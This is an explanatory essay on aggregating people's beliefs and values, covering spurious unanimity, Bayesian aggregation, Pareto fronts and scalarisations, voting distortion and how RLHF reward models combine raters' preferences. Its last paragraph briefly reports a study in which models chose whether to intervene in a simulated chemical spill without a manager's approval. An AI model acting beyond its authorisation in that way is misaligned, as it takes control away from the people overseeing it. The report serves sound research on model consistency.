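Mongin (2015) blames the Pareto principle in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to sweep away what they see as a backward way of life, and they welcome this. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without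 threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this gives an international organisation no reason to pay for it, because the organisation can only draw on people's reasons, and those conflict.

He also shows that spurious unanimity is common. In Savage's framework, people can divide events as finely as they like, so if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will rank infinitely many pairs of options the same way for opposite reasons.

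A critic could call it paternalistic to overrule people who all want the same thing. Mongin responds by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a people's decisions bind its government. If both towns vote for Plan A, the planner may have to carry it out, but she doesn't have to conclude that it is better for them.

### Deciding when unanimity counts

Gilboa and colleagues restrict Harsanyi's third assumption so that it no longer applies to the duel. The planner has to share everyone's indifference between two options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove from this condition that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions, and that her probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. The second result is more surprising because the condition doesn't cover cases where beliefs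 differ.

If everyone gives a wet decade a probability of one half, everyone is indifferent between Plan A and Plan B, so the planner must be too. She must then also give a wet decade a probability of one half, unless electricity and fish are equally good by her standards. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to all other events.

A planner who averages people's beliefs and utilities separately may reject something everyone wants. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa argued in 1968 that she sometimes should. Brandl gives an example with two experts, Ann and Bill, who want opposite results and each think a risky action has a 90% chance of producing the one they want. Each rates that result 1 and the other 0, so the risky action scores 0.9 for both. A safe action scores 0.9 for Ann and 0.8 for Bill, so Ann is indifferent and Bill prefers the risky action. But when the planner averages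 their beliefs and their utilities, she scores the risky action only 0.5 and the safe one 0.85.

The economists Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu proposed a "belief-proof" Pareto condition in 2021. The planner has to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone would keep it after adopting anyone else's beliefs. The duel fails this test, because Gentleman A would back down if he believed what Gentleman B believes. The condition applies to more cases than the one from Gilboa and colleagues, since people can agree that one option is better without agreeing on the exact odds. If Upper thinks a flood wall has a 30% chance of saving both towns and Lower thinks it has a 60% chance, both may want the wall at either figure. The planner still has to average people's beliefs, because when everyone agrees on the odds, swapping beliefs changes nothing and the earlier theorem applies.

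None of these conditions fixes the weights, but Brandl's method does, by combining relative utilitarianism with an equally weighted average of everyone's beliefs. He proves that it is the only method that meets six conditions. Under one of them, if a group is indifferent between two actions, a new member's preference breaks the tie, as long as the newcomer's beliefs differ from the group's only in ways that don't affect those actions. Another rules out treating some members differently from others, so a hydrologist who has measured the river for thirty years gets no more say about its future flow than someone who has never seen it. The method also has the problems of equal ranges.

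### The trouble with averaging beliefs

Averages also give strange results when people learn something. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes a duel with three possibilities, which are that A is stronger, B is stronger, or B has a better weapon. A wins only if he is stronger. The duelists' average probabilities for the three are 50%, 10% and 40%. In this version B doesn't mind dying, so the average utility is 0.5 if A wins and −2 if B wins.

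Now both men learn that B does not have a better weapon. If the planner averages their beliefs first and then updates the average, A's chance of winning becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, and she approves of the duel because it is worth about 0.08. If each man updates his own beliefs before she averages them, A's chance is only 72%, and she rejects the duel because it is worth −0.19.

Dietrich's solution uses geometric averages. For two people with equal weight, the planner multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. When new information rules out one possibility, the ratios between the others stay the same, so it no longer matters whether the planner averages before or after updating. Dietrich proves that, under a few other conditions, only rules of this type update properly. But his Pareto condition applies only when people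 agree about the probability of every event, including events that have no bearing on the choice. And if one person with any weight is certain that something won't happen, the planner must be too.

No method of averaging people's probabilities can recover information that they hold separately. Mongin asks us to imagine an urn with only a few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and are then asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks this has a 10% chance, since it requires the other person to have drawn one too. If both report 10%, any average is also 10%. But they can only both report 10% if both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

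*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) raises this problem against Gilboa and colleagues. The two people agree on the probability, so the restricted condition applies, and the planner must accept a bet that both would reject if they shared what they know. Upper and Lower could be in the same position if one knows the state of the reservoir and the other the state of the riverbed.

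Talking to each other would help in that case, as Mongin notes for the urn. More broadly, Pivato and Tchouante think that choosing the planner's probabilities is a question of evidence and choosing her social welfare function is a question of ethics, and they see no reason why one theorem should answer both.

### Bets on distant decimal places

Pivato and Tchouante therefore look for events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, whatever else they believe about the world. One example uses the digits of tomorrow's river level, written as a decimal fraction of the height of the banks. Suppose one forecaster thinks that higher levels are more likely, in proportion to their height, and another thinks the reverse. The first forecaster gives a 19% chance that the first decimal digit will be a 9, and the second gives 1%. For the second digit, their probabilities are 10.9% and 9.1%, and for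 the third they are 10.09% and 9.91%. By the tenth digit, the difference is negligible. The same happens with any beliefs that spread smoothly over the possible levels.

Digits like these can replace the lottery in Harsanyi's proof. The planner could build the dam if the tenth digit is between 0 and 3, leave the river alone if it is between 4 and 7, and dig the canal if it is 8 or 9. Everyone would put the chances very close to 40%, 40% and 20%, however much they disagree about the weather. Pivato and Tchouante require the planner to follow unanimous preferences only in the limit, as such bets move to later and later digits. They prove that her utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, but that her beliefs can be anything, so she can take her probabilities from hydrologists and her utilities from the towns.

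This version gives up the most, because unanimity about a real dam or a real duel does not constrain the planner unless she adds other principles. She also has to find her own probabilities, and the towns may not trust the hydrologists she asks. But this version keeps the part of Harsanyi's argument that concerns differences in values, and it doesn't require her to average conflicting beliefs when evidence might settle the disagreement.

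To use any of these methods, the planner has to know what people value apart from what they expect, and the river table doesn't separate the two. Lower's 0 for the dam may include a forecast that the fish will die. The planner would need to ask people to rate the dam if the fish survive and if they die, and separately how likely the fish are to survive.

Observing choices may not be enough to separate them either. Suppose Lower accepts a deal that delivers extra water only in dry years. It may think dry years are likely, or it may need water more when they come. Economists call the second possibility state-dependent utility, and Mongin explicitly sets it aside. A planner who mistakes Lower's greater need for a pessimistic forecast might correct the forecast and send the water somewhere else.

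## Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

A planner who knows every town's utilities can put off choosing weights by treating each town's utility as a separate objective and looking for options that do well on all of them. Engineers face the same problem when they want a car to be fast, cheap and fuel-efficient, and the field that studies it is called multi-objective optimisation.

With two towns, every option is a point on a graph whose axes show Upper's and Lower's utility. The Pareto front is the set of points for the Pareto-optimal options. In the river example, the dam at (10, 0), the weir at (4, 4) and no dam at (0, 10) are all on the front. A leaky weir at (3, 3) would not be on it, because the original weir is better for both towns. The planner can reject the leaky weir without knowing how Upper's units compare with Lower's, but she needs another rule to choose among the other three.

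A scalarisation is a rule that turns several objectives into one number to maximise. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed positive weight and adds the results. Utilitarianism is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with or without equal weights, so it is one scalarisation among many.

### Why no weights select the weir

Suppose the planner gives Upper's utility a weight of *w* and Lower's a weight of 1 − *w*. The dam scores 10*w*, building no dam scores 10(1 − *w*), and the weir scores 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4. The weir never has the highest score, because the dam scores at least 5 if *w* is at least 1/2, and building no dam scores more than 5 if *w* is lower. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for such problems, calls a Pareto-optimal option like this unsupported.

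On the graph, maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right until it touches an option. The weights set the ruler's angle. The weir lies below the straight line between the dam and no dam, so whatever its angle, the ruler touches one of those two first.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the same numbers to explain how a weighted sum can neglect people. They imagine a delivery company whose software maximises completed deliveries while service to some places gets much worse. When its engineers raise the weight on those places, service to other places gets worse. In the river example, raising *w* from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the choice from no dam to the dam, which moves the whole loss from Upper to Lower.

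Emmerich and Deutz (2025) show in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* that whether this happens depends on the shape of the front. If the front bulges outwards, as a quarter circle does, each point on it is optimal for some set of positive weights, except where the trade-off is infinitely steep or flat, as at the quarter circle's two ends. If the front bends inwards, weighted sums find only its ends.

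One of their examples is a rectangular plot of land that should have a large area and a short fence. The Pareto-optimal plots are all squares. A square with sides of length *s* has an area of *s*² and a fence of length 4*s*, so with equal weights it scores *s*² − 4*s*. If the sides can be at most 10, the score is 0 for no plot, −4 for sides of 2 and 60 for sides of 10. Whatever the weights, either the largest plot or no plot gets the highest score, even though a medium-sized one might be sensible.

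Weights can be misleading even when the front bulges outwards. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, examined why evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced options. Suppose the towns can build a weir of any height, and that if Upper gets *x*, Lower gets 10 − *x*²/10. Raising Upper's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increases its utility by about 0.7, while raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its utility by 2.5. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.9 does nothing, because Upper already has the full 10. A town that negotiates for a larger weight may therefore not know how much utility it would gain.

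### Tossing a coin instead

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the weir should lose, since both towns prefer a fair coin toss between the dam and no dam. More generally, if the list of options is finite, then for any unsupported option, some lottery over supported options gives everyone at least as much expected utility and gives someone more. So if the planner treats lotteries as options and judges them by expected utility, the front has no inward bends and weighted sums can reach all of it.

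This reply works when each town's expected utility is what matters. The towns can hardly object to that beforehand, since their utilities come from their own choices between lotteries. But a planner may also care about the actual outcome. Suppose she wants the product of the two towns' utilities to be high. The coin toss gives each town an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25, while the weir's product is 16. Yet after the toss one town has 10 and the other has 0, so the product is always 0. Fan and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they average the product over possible outcomes, which avoids calling a policy fair when it is unfair every time it is carried out.

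In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) suggest averaging each person's utility first when people will carry out a policy many times and the results accumulate, and averaging the product when only a single run matters. If the towns were deciding who gets the water each week, they could take turns, and over a year each would get about half of what it wants. But a dam may stand for a century, so the town that loses the toss has to live with the result.

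### Rules that choose the weir

Other scalarisations select the weir without a coin toss:

| Rule | Dam (10, 0) | Weir (4, 4) | No dam (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Maximin: the lower of the two utilities | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Nash product: one utility times the other | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Threshold: number of towns that get at least 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chebyshev distance: the larger shortfall from 10 (smaller is better) | 10 | 6 | 10 |

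The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. One advantage over the sum is that the planner doesn't need an exchange rate between the towns' units. Doubling all of Upper's utilities doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same.

However, unlike the sum, the product needs a meaningful zero. If we add 100 to everyone's utilities, the dam's product is 110 × 100 = 11,000 and the weir's is 104 × 104 = 10,816, so the dam ranks higher. In bargaining theory, zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If Lower has a legal right to refuse any construction, failing to agree means no dam, and the weir would leave Lower 6 worse off than that. A planner who measures gains from that starting point has no reason to build the weir.

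The other rules also require choices. With a threshold of 5 instead of 3, the weir satisfies neither town and comes last. The Chebyshev rule can also use weights. If the planner multiplies Upper's shortfall by *w* and Lower's by 1 − *w*, the weir wins whenever *w* is between 0.375 and 0.625. Emmerich and Deutz explain that, with suitable weights, this rule can select any point on any front, including unsupported points. The rule can also tie an option with a better one. For example, a weir that gave Upper 4 and Lower 5 would have the same largest shortfall as the original. The usual way to break such ties is to add a tiny fraction of the ordinary sum.

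Kim and colleagues group several of these rules into a family, the generalised *p*-means. The planner raises each utility to the power *p*, averages the results and raises the average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the plain sum does. As *p* approaches 0, it ranks them as the Nash product does, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it becomes maximin. Lower values of *p* give more priority to the worse-off. In the river example, the rule favours the weir when *p* is below about 0.76.

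Each of these rules is a single function of the towns' utilities, so a planner who rejects the weighted sum can still rank outcomes by one number, although she loses some of the sum's convenience.

She may give up easy computation. Suppose she has to divide thirty indivisible items between the towns, and each town's utility is the sum of what its items are worth to it. She can maximise the total by deciding on each item separately and giving it to the town that values it more. To maximise the product, she has to consider the items together, because the same gain in utility raises the product more when it goes to a town that has received little. Fan and colleagues use this problem to prove that maximising the expected Nash product over a sequence of decisions is APX-hard, which means that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to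 the best result in every case. Maximising the product of expected utilities is much easier, but it brings back the coin toss.

### What people call a good compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the sum or the Nash product. They asked American adults which of three health proposals was the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. Depending on the question, the proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or lengthened lives. In one question about cost, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

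In the main set of questions where the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum when people saw only numbers. When people also saw charts, 67% to 76% matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Guessing would have matched each rule a third of the time. One chart showed each proposal as an area, which makes the sum easy to see, but at least two-thirds of the answers from people who saw only that chart still matched the product. People also preferred the product's choices to those of maximin and those of a sum with a penalty for inequality.

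When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers given without charts matched it, so many people probably found the raw numbers hard to use. The question also asked for a compromise, and someone might think the best compromise is not the best policy.

A better utilitarian reply is that the questions were about amounts of dollars, minutes, days and years, and an extra dollar usually does less for someone who has already saved a hundred. Moore and colleagues note that if each group's well-being rises with the logarithm of what it receives, the option with the most total well-being is also the one with the highest product of dollars. Their results therefore count against adding up dollars or years more than against adding up utilities.

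They also checked how often the choice of rule matters. When they drew the numbers at random between 1 and 101, the sum and the product gave different answers about 17% of the time. The rate was only about 1.5% for a collection of everyday moral dilemmas and 0.7% for cases from the Moral Machine. Moore and colleagues call these figures rough estimates, because the rate depends heavily on how researchers turn a dilemma into numbers.

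### One reward for several goals

Weighted sums have a special role in reinforcement learning, which trains software by giving it a reward after each action. Training searches for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. Researchers typically use rewards that are scalar, meaning a single number, and Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current situation and action.

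Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markovian reward can replace several. Suppose software controls the gates that release the river's water, with one reward for Upper and another for Lower. The planner has a rule that ranks every policy by the expected total of each reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if some scalar Markovian reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the two rewards does too.

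Skalse and Abate describe this as a version of Harsanyi's theorem. The possible histories of the river correspond to outcomes, and each town's total reward in a history corresponds to its utility. Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every lottery over them. The river may have infinitely many possible histories, and the policies may be able to produce only some lotteries over them, so Skalse and Abate needed a new proof.

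The theorem excludes maximin unless one town does at least as badly as the other under every policy. It also excludes these rules:

- Lexicographic rules, which maximise one reward and use the next only to break ties. Some of the respondents in Ghana and Kenya who never accepted cash in place of a life may have had preferences like this.
- Rules that count how many rewards reach a threshold.
- Rules that maximise one reward provided that another has reached a minimum.

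Each of these has trivial exceptions, such as a minimum that every policy meets.

Suppose the software can send each week's water either to Upper's turbines or to Lower's fish. Under maximin, the goal is to raise the lower of the two totals, so the right choice each week depends on which town has received less so far. A Markovian reward for this week's choice can't depend on that.

There are two ways around the theorem, and each has drawbacks. The first is to ask only that one particular policy come out best. Skalse and Abate show that some scalar reward achieves this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. But the planner would have to know the right policy in advance. Training also rarely finds the exact best policy in a complicated environment, so they argue that a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

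The planner can also add a record of past releases to the description of the current situation. With two towns and 52 weekly releases, this record is a single number between 0 and 52. With fifty places, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ possible records by the end of the year, so she would need to approximate. The record helps only if her rule is about what each town actually ends up with. If she applies maximin to expected totals, she prefers a coin toss to either of its results. No scalar reward can reproduce that preference, because the expected reward of a toss is never higher than the better of its two possible rewards.

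### How large a front can be

The front in the river example has only three points, but fronts can be much larger. Suppose the towns must plan thirty works, each designed to favour one town or the other. The first is worth 1 to the town it favours, the second 2, the third 4, with the value doubling each time. There are 2³⁰ possible plans, and each gives Upper a different total between 0 and 1,073,741,823, with Lower getting the rest. Any change that helps one town hurts the other, so all of these plans, more than a billion, are Pareto-optimal.

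The planner doesn't need to look at every plan, because ten of them closely represent the whole front. These ten give Upper 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11 of the total. For each of the billion plans, at least one of the ten is close enough that switching from it to that plan would raise neither town's utility by more than 10%.

Fan and colleagues warn that a front can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, here one per town, and the simplest kind of approximation does too. Suppose every utility lies between 1 and 1,000. Steps of 10% cover that range in 73 steps. For two towns, the planner can keep the best plan for Lower within each of Upper's steps, so she keeps at most 73 plans. For three towns, she needs one for each pair of steps, or up to 5,329. For ten, she needs up to about 6 × 10¹⁶.

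Pareto-optimality also rules out fewer options when there are more people to please. If each town scores 100 options at random, independently of the other towns, then on average about 5 options are Pareto-optimal for two towns, 14 for three and 28 for four.

A planner can find the supported options by trying different weights, so she might hope to use them as a shortlist. This works fairly well for costs she wants to keep low. *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that, with *n* objectives, every option has a supported alternative whose costs are each at most *n* times as high. To see why with two towns, suppose an option costs Upper *a* and Lower *b*. Weights of 1/*a* and 1/*b* give it a score of 2. The option with the lowest score under those weights scores at most 2, so it costs Upper at most 2*a* and Lower at most 2*b*.

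This guarantee does not hold for benefits. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) proves that every supported option can fall short of an unsupported one by an enormous factor in all but one of the objectives. Suppose three options give the towns benefits of (1,000,000, 1), (1, 1,000,000) and (1,000, 1,000). Weighted sums select only the first two, and each of these gives one town a thousandth of what the third option would give it.

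The river example shows that the guarantee for costs can fail if we count gains instead. If we count each town's loss from its best result, Lower loses 10 with the dam and 6 with the weir, so the dam is within the guaranteed factor of two. If we count gains, Lower's position is the same, but the dam gives it nothing and the weir gives it 4, so the dam is no longer within a factor of two.

### A short list of policies

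Kim and colleagues think a complete Pareto front is hard to use because it is usually large and takes a lot of computation, and because it doesn't show which idea of social welfare each policy serves. Their method instead produces a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every *p*-mean from maximin to the ordinary average.

The planner first chooses how close to optimal is close enough, say 90%. The method starts with a very low *p* and finds the best policy for it. It then raises *p* as far as it can while this policy still achieves at least 90% of the best possible result, finds the best policy for the new *p*, and repeats until *p* reaches 1. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the portfolio that depends on the required accuracy and the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of people or places.

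They tested the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, on simulated disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs phone-based health programmes for mothers. No portfolio had more than 10 policies. In the disaster test, a single policy achieved at least 71% of the best result for every *p* they checked. Two policies achieved 90%, and four achieved 99.8%. Five policies picked at random averaged 63%.

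These figures compare each portfolio with the best of a limited set of policies the researchers had already trained, so better policies may exist. In the taxi test, training was noisy enough that a portfolio of two policies scored 61%, while a portfolio of one scored 66%.

A portfolio like this covers disagreement about how much priority the worse-off should get, but it assumes that everyone's utilities are on the same scale and count equally. On the river, the weir is best when *p* is below about 0.76, and building the dam and building no dam tie for best when *p* is higher. A portfolio of only the weir and the dam would therefore include a best option for every *p*, but it would leave out the favourite option of people in Lower.

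### Whether the weights come back

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a Pareto front only postpones the problem of comparing values. One of his examples is an AI system that moderates online posts and has to balance freedom of expression against users' safety. The system eventually has to act on one option, and Spizzirri thinks it must then rely on implicit weights, choose arbitrarily or ask people to decide each time. He bases his argument on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, which would make any weights wrong.

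The river is a counterexample if "weights" means the fixed weights of a weighted sum. No such weights rank the weir first, so a planner who chooses it can't be using them implicitly.

But she is still making trade-offs. If she uses the Nash product, she values equal small gains for Upper and Lower the same when both towns have 4, but values the gain for Lower four times as much when Upper has 8 and Lower has 2. Her exchange rate depends on how well off the towns are and where she put the zero. If she uses a threshold instead, the trade-offs depend on where she set it. Spizzirri is right that someone has to make these judgments and that the front does not supply them.

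Choosing the weir shows only that she ranks it at least as high as either the dam or no dam. Every rule in the table except the plain sum is compatible with that, so her choice doesn't show that she had a complete set of exchange rates in mind. If she made many such choices consistently, somebody could write down a function that fits them. That function would describe her decisions, much as a consequentialiser's ranking describes a moral theory, but she would not have used it to make them.

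The towns could also decide by negotiating or voting, without anyone setting a rate between their utilities. Spizzirri objects that asking people every time does not scale. That is a serious problem for software that judges millions of posts a day, but a much smaller one for two towns that might build one dam in a century.

Seeing the front first helps the towns even if they end up arguing about weights. Residents may have no view on whether Upper deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.6, but they can discuss whether each town should accept 4 so that neither is left with nothing. If a planner had fixed the weights at the start and reported only the winner, residents would have seen either the dam or no dam, and might never have heard about the weir.

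## Learning one function from many people's choices

So far, the planner has known how much each town would gain from every option. In practice she has to work this out from votes, surveys or other choices, which usually show what people prefer but not how strongly. Even if she is sure that the option with the highest total utility is best, she may not be able to tell which one it is.

### What a vote leaves out

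Suppose 100 residents of the two towns vote on the dam, with 51 in favour and 49 against. We can put their utilities on one scale by making each person's add up to 1, the method that Sen contrasted with equal ranges. Each supporter slightly prefers the dam, with a utility of 0.51 for the dam and 0.49 for no dam. Each opponent cares a great deal, with a utility of 0 for the dam and 1 for no dam. The dam wins the vote, but its total utility is about 26, compared with about 74 for no dam.

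In 2006, the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion as a measure of this loss. It is the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable total utility and the total a rule achieves using only rankings or choices. In this vote the ratio is about 2.8. With two options it cannot exceed 3, because at least half the voters get at least 1/2 each from the winner.

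Any deterministic voting rule has a worst-case ratio of at least 3 between the best option's utility and the winner's. If two options tie, whichever one the rule picks might have only a quarter of the total utility, while the other has three quarters. A coin toss gets half of the total on average, so its worst-case ratio in a tied vote is 1.5.

These figures depend on the scale. If every resident's utilities span the same range, adding them up for two options is the same as counting votes, so the option with more votes would always have the higher total. But using that scale means assuming that all 100 residents care equally.

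Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, report that the distortion of any rule without randomness grows at least in proportion to *m*², where *m* is the number of options. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, achieves this rate. Its winner is the first choice of at least 1/*m* of the voters, and each of them gets at least 1/*m* utility from it, so it provides at least 1/*m*² of the highest possible total utility. Rules that use randomness can do better, but their distortion still grows at least in proportion to √*m*. For 100 options, *m*² is 10,000 and √*m* is 10, although the exact bounds also involve constants.

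The Borda count, a voting rule that uses the whole ranking, has infinite distortion. With four options, it gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. Suppose three equal groups vote like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dam | Weir | No dam | Canal |
| B | No dam | Weir | Canal | Dam |
| C | Canal | Weir | Dam | No dam |

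The weir wins with an average of 2 points, and the other options get 4/3 each. With these same rankings, the weir's total utility could be zero, if people care only about their first choice, or about three times that of any other option, if they like the weir almost as much as their first choice. Even in the second case, plurality voting gives the weir no votes.

Distortion is a pessimistic measure because it assumes the worst-case utilities that fit the votes. Gölz and colleagues complain that it favours plurality, a rule that voting specialists widely disregard. A planner who has some idea of how strongly people feel can often expect to do better than the worst case.

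### How a reward model combines its raters

Companies that train language models try to learn one function from many people on a much larger scale. They show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

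The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that if two answers have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), a rater prefers *a* with probability

*e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*)).

If *a* and the alternative have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing *a*. The chance rises to 73% if *a* scores one point higher, and to 95% if it scores three points higher. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

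If all raters share one utility function and sometimes make mistakes of this kind, the scores recover that function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters have different utility functions, the fit ranks answers by their Borda count instead. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins, which gives the same ranking as the points in a Borda election.

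In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank answers by how often they win, provided the answers face the same mix of opponents. Suppose an answer wins 70% of its comparisons but the current scores predict 60%. Raising its score would make the observed choices more probable, so the current scores are not the best fit. At the best fit, every answer's predicted win rate must equal its actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, the answers that win more often must have the higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

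Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. The low-income users need that information to work out how to pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if users always choose what they prefer, answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons and get a low score, which would be the same if the 20% gained 1,000 units.

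This isn't just a matter of the majority getting its way. Suppose 100 raters compare the dam, the weir and a leaky weir, which everyone likes slightly less than the sound one:

| Option | Utility for 60 raters | Utility for 40 raters | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Weir | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Leaky weir | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 20% |

In every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. Yet the weir gets the highest score, because it beats the leaky weir every time, while the dam loses to each of the other two options 40% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist.

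Without the leaky weir, the dam would win by 60% to 40%, so adding this slightly worse copy of the weir puts the weir first. Halpern and colleagues think this matters especially for language models, which can produce any number of near-copies by rewording an answer. Procaccia and others proposed a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but somebody then has to decide when two answers count as similar.

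How developers process the data can also change the winner. Many record only which answer most raters preferred, not the size of the majority. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the fitted function then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The dam wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

Raters may also have a reason to lie. If the 60 supporters of the dam claimed to prefer the leaky weir to the sound one, the sound weir's win rate would fall to 40% and the leaky weir's would rise only to 50%. The dam would then have the highest score.

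Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit does rank answers by average utility when raters' departures from the average behave like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer. Disagreement over style might roughly meet this condition, but disagreement over the Pell Grant does not, because one group of users cares far more than everyone else about one kind of answer.

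In practice, a reward model also can't learn a separate score for each answer, because it has to score answers that nobody has rated. It bases its scores on features that many answers share. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model which adds up weighted features can rank one answer above another even when every rater preferred the second. The weights that best fit all the comparisons together can still get a unanimous comparison wrong. This violates the Pareto principle, which the plain sum always satisfies.

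### How much average utility a single reward can lose

Real raters are less consistent than the ones in these examples, and this helps. Someone who hardly cares which of two answers is better will choose almost at random, while someone who cares a lot will nearly always choose the same one. Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. The parameter β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. When β is 5, a rater whose utility is 0.1 higher for one answer chooses it 62% of the time, and a rater whose utility is 1 higher chooses it 99% of the time.

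Suppose the 20% of users who need the grant information get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from other content, while the remaining 80% get 0.1 from other content and 0 from the grant information. With β at 5, the first group chooses the grant information 99% of the time and the second chooses it 38% of the time. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%. The grant information therefore wins almost exactly half of all comparisons, and the reward model scores the two answers about equally, although the grant information gives users 2.5 times as much utility on average.

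Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that, if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β).

This bound is about 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. The distortion of RLHF is always higher than the bound but no higher than the bound's square, so when β is 10 it lies between 5 and 25. Unlike the distortion of ordinary voting rules, it doesn't have to grow with the number of options.

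These limits assume that training can move the language model to whichever answers score highest. Developers usually penalise a model for departing too far from its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose nearly everyone gets 1 from answer C, 0.1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, but two people in 10,000 get 1 from B and 0 from the others. If β is 10, C beats both A and B almost every time, but those two people are enough to make B lose to C slightly less often than A does. If raters rarely compare A and B directly, B gets a higher score than A. This does no harm if the model can learn to give answer C. But if the original model almost never gave C, the penalty prevents it from learning to, and training pushes it towards B, even though A's average utility is 500 times B's.

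The proof applies only when raters see a very different mix of answers from what the original model produces. Developers can avoid that by having raters compare answers drawn from the model itself, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be in that case.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other permitted model's answers. In the example with the leaky weir, it would choose the dam. If majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes several answers. Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that the proof allows, even with the penalty. But when β is 10, this guarantees only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

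These results don't measure how much utility real users have lost, and they assume that everyone's utilities are already on one scale. But they do show that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population evenly split between strong opposing preferences can produce the same data as one that doesn't care at all.

Asking each person a second question can help distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If both questions ask people to weigh electricity against fish, nearly everyone in a sharply divided population will favor the same side twice, while people who don't care will do so only half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe several results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the distribution of preferences, if those preferences have a simple enough structure. How long people take to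 answer can also indicate how much they care.

Even with a perfect reward model, the trained system might not act on one consistent ranking. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) had nine leading models act in three simulated dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in a chemical spill without a manager's approval. Rewording a dilemma without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Three dilemmas are a small sample, but a system whose choices depend this much on wording isn't maximising any sensible utility function over outcomes.

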